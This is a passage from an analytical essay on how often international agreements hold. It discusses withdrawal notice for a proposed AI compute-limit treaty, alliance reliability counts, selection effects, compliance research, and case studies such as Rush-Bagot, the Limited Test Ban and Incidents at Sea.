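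The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training.

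This leaves no time for anyone to notice the construction or decide what to do. If *b* is the building time, *d* the delay before a member gives notice, and *n* the notice period, the member is free in time only if

*d* + *n* ≤ *b*

With a building time of four months and a delay of two, notice can be at most two months. If the outsider needs a year to build, the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site, notice can be up to ten months. Finke's figure is therefore too long for the four-month case and shorter than necessary for the one-year case.

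Finke calculates that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten required longer. Four months would not be unusual, but many of those agreements have nothing to do with weapons, and their notice periods don't show how fast a rival could act.

The length of notice also has to protect the members from each other, and here the earlier cases are more useful:

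| Agreement | Notice | How soon a country could benefit from leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Britain's first new battleship took almost four years to build |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | The first American interceptors were in place two years after the treaty ended |
| INF Treaty | Six months | The United States tested a banned type of missile 16 days after it ended |
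| New START | Three months | Either country could add hundreds of warheads within weeks |

Notice gave good protection in the first two cases because building the weapons took years longer than the notice period. An AI limit would be closer to New START. A member that already runs large data centres for permitted work could use the four months' notice to buy chips, collect data and test methods below the cap, then start a forbidden training run as soon as the notice expired.

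Under ordinary withdrawal rules, the other members would stay bound until their own notices took effect, so a government that took a month to respond would be bound a month longer than the country that left. A month would hardly matter for battleships, but Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so it would be a seventh of that lead. The Washington treaty avoided this problem by letting one notice end the limits for everyone on the same day. An AI agreement could copy that rule but let only the largest powers end the limits for everyone.

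Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is evidence for a fixed period without an ordinary exit, but it also let a party at war suspend its obligations. A government locked into a cap on AI might see little choice except to cheat. Article 62 would be a poor substitute for a withdrawal clause. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might satisfy it, but the article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke's scenario would have foreseen this one.

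The five-year term carries a larger risk than the notice period. If the parties could not agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. An extension would need their consent, so a major power that wanted to leave could refuse, without giving notice or naming an extraordinary event. Developers who expected this would prepare for the expiry date, as British shipyards did for 1 January 1937. The parties could reverse the default so the cap continued until they agreed to lift it, but a government worried about being trapped would then be less willing to sign.

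## How often commitments are kept, and why the figures mislead

Case studies show how governments break their promises, but not how often. To estimate that, forecasters use a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases that ended in a particular way. If 30 of 40 comparable agreements held for ten years, the base rate is 75 percent. A forecaster would start near 75 percent and adjust for how the new deal differs from the earlier ones.

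A forecaster's *reference class* is the set of past cases treated as similar to the new one, and choosing it is harder than calculating the rate. The US Senate voted down only 1.4 percent of the treaties it decided, but about one in ten agreements limiting American weapons never won approval. A new arms treaty belongs to both classes. The narrower class is a closer match, but chance affects a rate more when it is based on fewer cases. If 8 of 10 past agreements held, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 49 to 94 percent. If 80 of 100 held, it is about 71 to 87 percent.

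There seems to be no standard count of how often agreements between great powers hold. Researchers have counted most carefully for military alliances, because a war shows publicly whether an ally keeps its promise.

### Four counts of alliances in war

An alliance may commit a country to fight for its ally, to stay neutral, or not to attack. For each war, researchers check which countries in it had allies, whether the war triggered their commitments, and what each ally did.

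Estimates of how often allies keep their commitments in war differ widely. The political scientist Alan Sabrosky found in 1980 that allies honoured 27 percent of the alliances tested by war, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for Norway's defence research institute. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) puts the rate at 74.5 percent for 1816 to 1944. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extends the data to 2003 and puts it at 50 percent. The latest count, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), covers two hundred years and finds that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war.

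Most of the increase from 27 to 74.5 percent came from checking what each treaty required. Early researchers mainly looked at whether a country joined its ally's war. But many alliances apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some promise only neutrality. For example, the United States limited its promise in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of communist aggression, so that treaty did not require it to help Pakistan against India in 1971.

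Suppose twenty wars involve a country with an ally, and the ally joins in only six. It looks as if allies kept their promises 30 percent of the time. But say the treaty did not apply in eight of the wars, and in three others the ally had promised only to stay neutral and did so. Allies then kept nine of the twelve promises that applied, or 75 percent.

The drop to 50 percent came largely from the years after 1945. Storm's figures from the same data cover defence pacts, in which countries promise military help against an attack. They are consistent with countries keeping 36 of 59 promises (61 percent) before 1945 and 6 of 43 (14 percent) since then.

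Storm thinks this makes recent alliances look worse than they are, and several of the counting rules support that view:

- **What counts as a war.** The data include only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in twelve months. NATO members have invoked their mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attackers were not a state, so the case is missing.
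- **What counts as help.** An ally has to take part in the war, by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. Weapons, bases and shows of force do not count.
- **What the treaty requires.** Most American defence treaties with a single country only commit each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes." The researchers treat this as a promise to fight.

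All three rules matter for the American record. By this method, the United States faced five tests of its defence pacts between 1945 and 2003 and failed every one. One came in 1958, when China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan. The United States sent warships and aircraft and escorted supply convoys, and the crisis subsided without American forces joining the fighting. The method counts this as a violation, though it looks more like a kept promise than a broken one. Two more tests came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

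The result also depends on whether researchers count alliances or allies. Suppose countries honour seven of nine two-country alliances, while a 21-member pact fails because one member is attacked and the other 20 don't help. The rate is 70 percent by alliance (7 of 10) but 24 percent by ally (7 of 29). Chiba and colleagues estimate both rates. They too find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but they trace the low figure for that group to a few closely related cases.

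Two-thirds is probably the best single figure for alliances, because it comes from a study that used updated data and tested several ways of counting. It is a weak base rate for arms deals, though. Keeping an alliance promise may mean going to war within days, while keeping an arms limit only means continuing to refrain from building certain weapons. That is much easier on any one day, but it leaves a government thousands of days on which to change its mind.

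### What predicts a broken alliance

An average rate also hides large differences between countries. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) used the 1816–1944 data to examine which countries broke their promises and when. Leeds reasoned that leaders have to give something up to form an alliance, so they seldom make one they expect to break. Most violations should therefore occur when a government loses little by breaking its promise or when conditions have changed since signature.

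The data fit both explanations. Changes in a country's power, or in how it made policy, strongly predicted a broken alliance. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their promises, which Leeds attributes to the fact that they suffer less for doing so. A major power can defend itself without the ally it abandons, and an autocrat has less to fear from voters.

A change in how a country makes policy is larger than an ordinary change of leader. A revolution or a coup would qualify, but the American election of 2016, which led to the exit from the Iran nuclear deal, would not. The finding is still relevant to informal agreements, since a president who can end a deal alone may do so without any larger change.

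The result for democracies is the least certain. *A Winning Proposition?*, Long's paper on allies' military records, describes two studies that seem to disagree. Kurt Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longer than others, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies are less likely to come to an ally's aid. Both could be true, because an alliance can last for decades without anyone invoking it. More recent research, summarised in IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, concludes that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out, not on domestic institutions.

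A forecaster should therefore give little weight to whether a country is a democracy and more to whether the balance of power is likely to shift during the agreement. The finding on major powers also suggests that any rate of kept commitments calculated for all states is somewhat too high for the United States, Russia or China, but the data end before the nuclear age, so they can't be used to estimate by how much.

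### Whether treaties change anything

A government may keep a commitment that only requires what the government would have done anyway. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers therefore compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

The largest review of such research took about ten years. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian legal scholar, explained the method in an article for Democracy Without Borders. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies into overall estimates, a method called *meta-analysis*.

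The review *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found consistent evidence that treaties worked only in trade and finance. It did not find the intended effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters or security. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help in those fields, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

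That evidence for enforcement is encouraging but hard to apply to great powers. The project's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement broadly, including legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". A court fine on a small trading state is very different from the threat of a new arms race. Governments that accept strong enforcement may also have already intended to comply, in which case their treaties would look more effective even if nobody ever used the penalties.

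The review does not measure compliance, which is different from whether a treaty achieves its purpose. A treaty might require governments to publish their military budgets in the hope of preventing wars. If every party publishes an honest budget but wars are just as common as before, the treaty has failed despite perfect compliance. A treaty can also do a great deal of good while several parties break it.

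It also covers only treaties whose effects someone had tried to measure statistically. Measuring those effects is easiest when many countries join, many stay out, and good data exist for both groups. A nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow has two parties and no comparable outsiders. The general result for security treaties is therefore weak evidence about how New START affected the number of deployed warheads, and it cannot provide a base rate for whether such a treaty will hold.

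### Alliances that nobody attacks

The alliance counts also have a problem that better coding cannot fix. Researchers can see whether a country honours a defence pact only after someone attacks its ally, when the pact has already failed to deter the attack. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the observable cases are not a fair sample of those people want to know about.

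In the political scientist Alastair Smith's version of the argument, as Long describes it, an attacker would rather fight one country than two, so it picks a victim whose allies it expects to stay out. Wars therefore test unreliable alliances far more often than reliable ones.

Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 firm ones the allies would certainly fight, and in 20 weak ones they would fight 40 percent of the time. If attackers challenged every alliance, allies would honour 88. But attackers challenge only 4 of the firm alliances and 10 of the weak ones. Allies honour all 4 firm alliances and 4 of the weak ones, so the observed rate is 8 in 14, or 57 percent.

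This distortion has probably grown. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances in force between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 percent of those in force since. Recent tests have seldom involved major powers, perhaps because few countries want to attack an ally of a state with nuclear weapons.

The bias may be smaller than the example suggests. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that unreliable alliances deter fewer disputes but make the disputes that occur less likely to escalate. A country that expects no help has good reason to give in before a war starts. If half of the 10 targets with weak alliances did so, only 5 would face a war, and 2 of those 5 would get help. The observed rate would rise to 6 in 9, or 67 percent.

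Storm argues that researchers should count successful deterrence as reliability. That would go too far in many cases, because an alliance can also remain untested when nobody wanted to attack its members. Peace shows at most that potential attackers did not think the alliance weak enough to be worth challenging.

For arms limits, missing cases distort the record in the other direction, making compliance look more common than it was. Someone listing treaty violations in 1978 would have had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, although Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program, was already at work. Any compliance rate for arms treaties counts undiscovered violations as compliance, so it is an upper limit on how often governments complied.

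### Promises that were easy to keep

Governments generally comply with treaties, and in the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes made the best-known case for this view in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments seldom set out to cheat, and instead fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions change. They therefore recommended that the parties treat most violations as problems to solve together, by clarifying the rules, offering technical and financial help, and making it easier to see what each party is doing. Sanctions, they argued, are costly, fall mainly on weaker countries and may start a cycle of retaliation.

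In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use the term "managerial school" for the view that high compliance with treaties shows enforcement to be unimportant. They accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. They compare this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, finds no increase in mistakes at the next concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, when the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces.

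The most important measure is *depth of cooperation*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deep treaties need enforcement. In the model, two countries agree to cut tariffs that would each be 100 percent without a deal. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Under the paper's assumptions about how much governments value the future, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

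A treaty can have a high compliance rate without changing what any country does. Suppose 100 countries are considering a cap of 100 missiles each. Forty plan to exceed the cap and 60 do not. Fifty countries sign, 48 of them from the group that already planned to stay within it. If the treaty changes nobody's plans, 48 of the 50 signatories will stay within the cap, and so will 12 of the 50 countries that didn't sign. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly credit the treaty with raising compliance from 24 to 96 percent.

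Now suppose 50 countries sign a stricter treaty that does change what some of them do:

| | Easy treaty | Demanding treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories that would have stayed within the limit anyway | 48 | 20 |
| Signatories that stay within it because of the treaty | 0 | 20 |
| Signatories that exceed it | 2 | 10 |
| Compliance rate | 96% | 80% |
| Share of signatories whose conduct the treaty improved | 0% | 40% |

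The demanding treaty has five times as many violators and achieves much more.

Two American arms agreements provide some support for Downs and colleagues, since neither required much that the governments did not already intend to do. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the level the two countries already had or were building. SALT II would have let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 percent between signature and 1985. Downs and colleagues estimate that it would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

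The INF Treaty and START I are harder for Downs and colleagues' theory to explain, because both required deep cuts and neither contained penalties. They reply that the cuts may have been less demanding than they looked, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible for START I, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed five months before the Soviet Union broke up, but less so for the INF Treaty of 1987. The reply also makes the theory difficult to disprove. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can always claim that a treaty that held was less demanding than it looked.

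Their evidence from trade is stronger because it shows depth and enforcement increasing together. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member objects. Great powers can still undo such a system. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which left the organisation's appeals body unable to hear cases from December 2019.

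The two schools also disagree about why violations happen. Downs and colleagues point to the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20 percent heavier than Japan announced under the Washington Naval Treaty. Neither confusion about the rules nor lack of money would lead a country to build an oversized warship. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but it is a poor example because Japan started building it after the treaty had expired.

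Each school probably explains a different kind of failure. China's missed purchases under the Phase One trade deal fit the managerial view fairly well, because the target was probably out of reach from the start, but Biopreparat and Russia's INF missile do not fit it at all. Limits on weapons that a rival wants and can hide are more like those two cases, so a forecaster should not expect better consultation to make up for weak enforcement.

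### The dispute over the IMF's currency rule

Two groups of researchers have used an International Monetary Fund rule to try to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it. A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for trade and other everyday international transactions. Members choose when to accept it and cannot formally take the promise back. The IMF does not directly reward them for accepting or punish them for staying out.

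*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) covers up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in about 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for those that had not. After allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

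von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that much of the improvement came first. Among countries that eventually accepted the rule, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the few years before they did so. The IMF usually encouraged members to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Comparing countries inside and outside the rule is therefore like testing a drug by letting people decide for themselves whether to take it.

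Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, cannot be measured. Von Stein used a statistical model to estimate how these factors affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. The estimated effect of the promise fell to at most about 13 points, and it almost disappeared for countries that had gone two or more years without restrictions. Von Stein concludes that the treaty had little power of its own to constrain governments.

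In a reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argued that governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, and that the promise then gives them a further reason to comply when conditions get worse. Improvement before signature may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments remove restrictions to prepare for it.

They also showed that the correction for hidden factors explained only part of the gap between the two estimates. Running von Stein's model without the correction raised the effect for a country that had restricted payments in the past year from 9.8 points to 13.7. Most of the remaining difference came from other choices, especially how each study allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions.

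Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and found an effect close to Simmons's original one. Matching does not settle the question, because two countries can look alike in the data while their governments have different intentions. But von Stein's model relies on strong assumptions about factors that nobody can observe. The promise probably had some effect, most likely in the first years after a country lifted its restrictions, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

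Selection of this kind matters more for judging whether a treaty is worth signing than for predicting whether it will hold. If governments sign only treaties they already intend to follow, a signature is still good evidence that they will comply. Past compliance rates become misleading when a new treaty requires much more than earlier ones did. A 95 percent compliance rate for treaties that held each side to its existing plans would be a poor base rate for a treaty that required each side to stop its most important weapons programme.

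### Failures that people remember

Versailles, the Budapest Memorandum and the Iran nuclear deal are famous because they failed. Journalists and historians have little to say about agreements that work, or about violations that governments soon correct, such as the Soviet radar at Gomel.

Suppose 80 of 100 agreements hold and 20 fail. If 60 percent of the failures become well known but only 10 percent of the successes do, an informed reader will remember 12 failures and 8 successes. That reader would put the failure rate at 60 percent, three times the true figure.

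People can also overestimate how often agreements are kept. Governments celebrate the anniversaries of treaties they are proud of, and some failures attract no attention because a president never sent the treaty to the Senate or nobody discovered the cheating. For agreements between great powers, though, the publicity around broken promises probably has a larger effect, so people are more likely to underestimate compliance.

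The remedy is to start from a list compiled without regard to how the agreements turned out, such as an official treaty register, and then look up what happened to each. Even a complete register leaves out deals that negotiators abandoned, which would probably have failed more often than those that governments signed. The rate at which signed agreements are kept therefore overstates the chances of a deal signed only because leaders want a success to announce.

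## Agreements that held, and what set them apart

A feature common in failed agreements may be just as common in agreements that held, so studying only the failures can mislead. Suppose a new leader took office during 16 of 20 agreements that failed and 32 of 40 that held. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so a change of leader does not help predict which agreements fail. If inspectors lacked access in 12 of the 20 failures but only 8 of the 40 successes, the rates are 60 and 20 percent, and the difference is worth investigating. Lack of access still might not be a cause of failure, because governments that plan to cheat also tend to refuse inspectors.

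Three agreements between rivals have each lasted more than fifty years. For each, it helps to ask what the parties gave up and whether they would have done the same without a deal.

### Rush-Bagot, 1817

In the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the Great Lakes. *The Undefended Border* (Stacey, 1996) reports that by the war's end the British flagship on Lake Ontario was more powerful than Nelson's *Victory*, and the Americans were building two ships that would have been the largest in the world.

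The *Rush-Bagot Agreement* (1817) stopped this race. It was an exchange of two short notes between Bagot, the British minister in Washington, and Rush, the acting US secretary of state. The notes limited each country to one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Either side could leave on six months' notice. The Senate approved the agreement a year later.

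The Rush-Bagot agreement required the United States to give up very little, because Congress had already authorised the president to sell or lay up nearly the whole lake fleet to save money. Britain gave up more. Its ships on the lakes had helped save Canada in 1812, and the Americans could build ships there faster in a new war, as the British naval commander complained. But neither country had to destroy a ship or close a dockyard. Britain kept repairing its stored warships at Kingston until 1831, by which time they were hopelessly rotten.

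Both sides later exceeded the limits set by Rush-Bagot. Britain put gunboats on the lakes in 1838, after rebellions in Canada led to raids from American soil, and kept a sizeable force there for some years. The United States built the *Michigan*, an iron gunboat of nearly 600 tons, although the agreement allowed it only 400 tons in total. In late 1864, after Confederate soldiers raided Vermont from Canada, the United States gave six months' notice that it would end the agreement, but withdrew the notice before it took effect. The limits on ships and tonnage did not hold in the 1840s, but the agreement did hold in the sense that neither country went back to a building race.

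Stacey doubts that the agreement disarmed the border. It did not cover forts, and the two countries built more of them along the border in the next fifty years than in any other period. Britain also spent about a million pounds on a canal to supply its forces out of reach of American guns. The building stopped soon after 1871, when the Treaty of Washington, which did not mention armaments, settled the main quarrels left from the American Civil War. Stacey writes that disarmament came "simply because there was no longer any serious international disagreement."

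That explains the peace after 1871 better than it explains the previous fifty years, when both governments expected another war. They built many forts, which the agreement did not cover, but few of the warships it limited. This suggests that the agreement restrained them somewhat, though cost may have mattered more. The encyclopedia entry *Rush‐Bagot Agreement* notes that Britain preferred to spend its naval money on the high seas and that the United States was confident it could build ships quickly in a crisis.

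The agreement also survived because the parties kept changing it. In 1939 the US Navy had five vessels on the lakes, all well over 100 tons, and Canada agreed that they could stay and hold target practice. During the Second World War the two countries let each other build and arm ocean-going warships there. Since 1946 either has been free to station training ships on the lakes if it tells the other in advance. McManus (2009), in *Stability and Flexibility*, argues that this adaptability defines the agreement, and sees the security changes after the September 2001 attacks as another update. The parties have been close allies for the agreement's last eighty years, so that period is poor evidence about rivals.

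### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

The three governments had first tried to ban all tests. They could not agree on inspections, which the United States wanted because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the problem, because an explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect outside the other country's borders. The United States had discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949.

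History News Network reports that Harold Stassen, who had advised Dwight Eisenhower on disarmament, cited Rush-Bagot at the Senate hearings as a reason to approve the treaty. John F. Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union cheated. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 that September.

None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. Some underground tests leaked debris across borders, and Washington and Moscow complained to each other, but neither treated the leaks as a reason to leave.

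The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it. Both had just finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, so they needed atmospheric testing less than before when they gave it up.

Still, the superpowers probably would not have stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963 without a treaty. An informal pause in all testing had begun in late 1958 and ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed. France and China never joined the treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. If their conduct is any guide, the superpowers would eventually have stopped anyway, and the treaty led them to stop ten or fifteen years sooner.

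### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other by cutting across each other's path or aiming their guns. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after a low pass near an American aircraft carrier.

The two navies negotiated rules, which the US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed in Moscow in May 1972. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. Pilots must take care when approaching the other side's ships. The agreement does not limit how many ships either country has or where they sail, and it does not cover submerged submarines. The Soviet Union had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the United States refused.

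The main safeguard in this executive agreement is a yearly meeting at which naval officers review the past year's incidents in private. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

Dangerous incidents became less common but did not stop. Soviet ships aimed weapons at American ones in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic.

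The navies gave up little by behaving well except the chance to intimidate each other, and they protected their own crews. A captain who broke the rules could expect the same treatment within hours, whereas a government that secretly builds missiles may have years before its rival responds. The shared signals and yearly meetings probably made a difference, because both navies had the same reasons for caution in the 1960s, yet the incidents continued. Common sense would probably have prevented some of the collisions anyway.

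### Forty-four attempts at arms control

The three agreements have much in common, but common features can be found in any three successes. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, covers a much wider set of cases. It compares attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

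They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, and explain the results with two broad conditions. *Desirability* depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. *Feasibility* depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it and see what others are doing, and how many states must take part.

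A weapon's military value mattered most, and states have mostly given up weapons that were not very useful, such as bullets that leave undetectable fragments in the body. Complete bans held better than rules that allowed a weapon against only some targets. Before the Second World War, for instance, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, but both restrictions collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules worked mainly in peacetime agreements between two parties. Formal inspections were not essential if states could observe each other by other means, and fear that an enemy would respond in kind did more than the law to make states comply.

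An appendix, taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis, gives a short verdict on each of 44 attempts. They fall into these groups:

| Verdict | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Successful | 16 |
| Generally or largely successful, with exceptions | 8 |
| Mixed or partly successful | 5 |
| Short-lived, or successful for a time and then collapsed | 6 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 (59 percent) were at least generally successful. That rate is a poor guide to whether great powers will keep a deal on weapons they care about, because the successes include bans on weapons on the Moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, which nobody was close to deploying. Only five entries cover limits on major forces that great powers already had or were building: large warships, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons, and conventional forces in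 Europe. Four of the five were short-lived or collapsed. The fifth combines every agreement from SALT I to New START, which has since expired.

Whether an agreement counts as having held also depends on how long a forecaster needs it to last. The naval limits held for about fourteen years, Russia suspended the European forces treaty after fifteen, and the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty. All four would count as successes in a ten-year forecast.

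Some of the coding is generous. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one exception was the vast Soviet programme. That rating is reasonable for a treaty with more than a hundred members, most of which complied, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular rival will comply.

Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on success. Their list cannot really test this. All six of the informal or legally non-binding arrangements on it had at least some success, but three were tacit, such as the American and Soviet decisions not to deploy neutron bombs. Historians notice tacit restraint when it works, but a failed attempt may leave nothing to record.

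### Political change as an opening

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) has a larger list, with about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. The book is about when adversaries make such agreements and why only some include inspections.

Its answer is uncertainty about the other side, especially when domestic politics causes it. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest gives a rival reason to doubt what it thought it knew. States that had trusted each other to show restraint informally then *hedge* by writing the understanding down and exchanging some information. States that had expected each other to cheat may *risk* an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

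The second path is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 30 without inspections but only 5 with them, because it finds out about the cheating sooner. Inspections also reduce its payoff by 1, whether or not the rival cheats.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
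| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 percent | −26 | −4.5 |
| 50 percent | −10 | 1.5 |

The government refuses any deal when its estimate is 90 percent. When an upheaval in the rival's politics lowers that estimate to 50 percent, a deal with inspections becomes worthwhile, although the government still has no reason to trust its rival.

The INF Treaty is a good example. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The treaty the two governments signed included unusually intrusive inspections.

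Vaynman explains why rivals reach agreements but not how long the agreements last. If a political change can make a deal possible, though, a later change can also undo it. The Iran nuclear deal followed the election of a more moderate Iranian president in 2013, and the United States withdrew after its own 2016 election.

### A sceptic's reading of the same century

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute, Dodge (2026) thinks the United States has usually been worse off for signing arms control agreements. She says five mistaken beliefs lie behind American policy: that trade makes rivals peaceful, that arms talks improve relations, that rivals build weapons mainly in response to American ones, that rivals think as Americans do, and that they will keep their promises or respond to pressure if they don't.

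Much of the evidence concerns violations that brought little punishment, from German rearmament after Versailles to the Russian missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Dodge, like Senator Wallop in the 1980s, blames leaders who do not want to admit that their agreement has failed. She recommends giving every American negotiating team a group of critics to challenge its assumptions. She also recommends that Congress require the administration to say in advance which violations are likely and what it would do about them.

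Dodge's proposals are sensible, and the record supports her point about weak responses. It gives less support to her claim that the problem is mainly authoritarian states ignoring treaties while the United States obeys them. The United States left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying, and the Iran deal while Iran was within the deal's main limits. Dodge also gives American pressure little credit for the Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar, although Washington had refused to conclude START I until Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar. She gets some details wrong, such as listing Germany among the countries that exceeded the tonnage limits in the Washington naval agreements, which Germany never signed.

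Her broader argument comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". He argued that hostile states need limits but will not accept any that matter, while friendly states do not need them. Rush-Bagot after 1871 supports this. But hostile states did agree to the Limited Test Ban and the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the Cold War, and both survived its worst years. Gray could answer that they were unimportant because neither reduced anyone's arsenal. That is partly right, but they were still worth having because they reduced fallout and collisions between nuclear-armed navies.

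Dodge and Vaynman disagree most clearly about the INF Treaty. Dodge thinks it became possible because relations were already improving under Gorbachev, while Vaynman thinks doubt about the Soviet leadership was enough. American officials were still unsure of Soviet intentions at the Miami meeting, which supports Vaynman on the timing. Dodge's view fits later events better, because Russia developed a missile the treaty banned as its relations with the West got worse.

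### Twelve agreements compared

The first six agreements in the table are still largely observed or held at least until they were due to end. The other six failed. "Cost" means how much the most reluctant party had to give up compared with what it would otherwise have done.

| Agreement | Did the US Senate approve it? | Easy to verify? | Cost | New government or shift in power? | Available response | Outcome |
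| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush-Bagot, 1817 | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Build warships | Mostly held, with early breaches |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | Build warships | Held to 1936 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Resume tests | Held |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Yes | Low | Yes | Harass in return | Mostly held |
| SALT II, 1979 | No | Mostly | Low | Yes | Build more launchers | Held to 1986 |
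| New START, 2010 | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Low | Yes | Load stored warheads | Held to 2026 |
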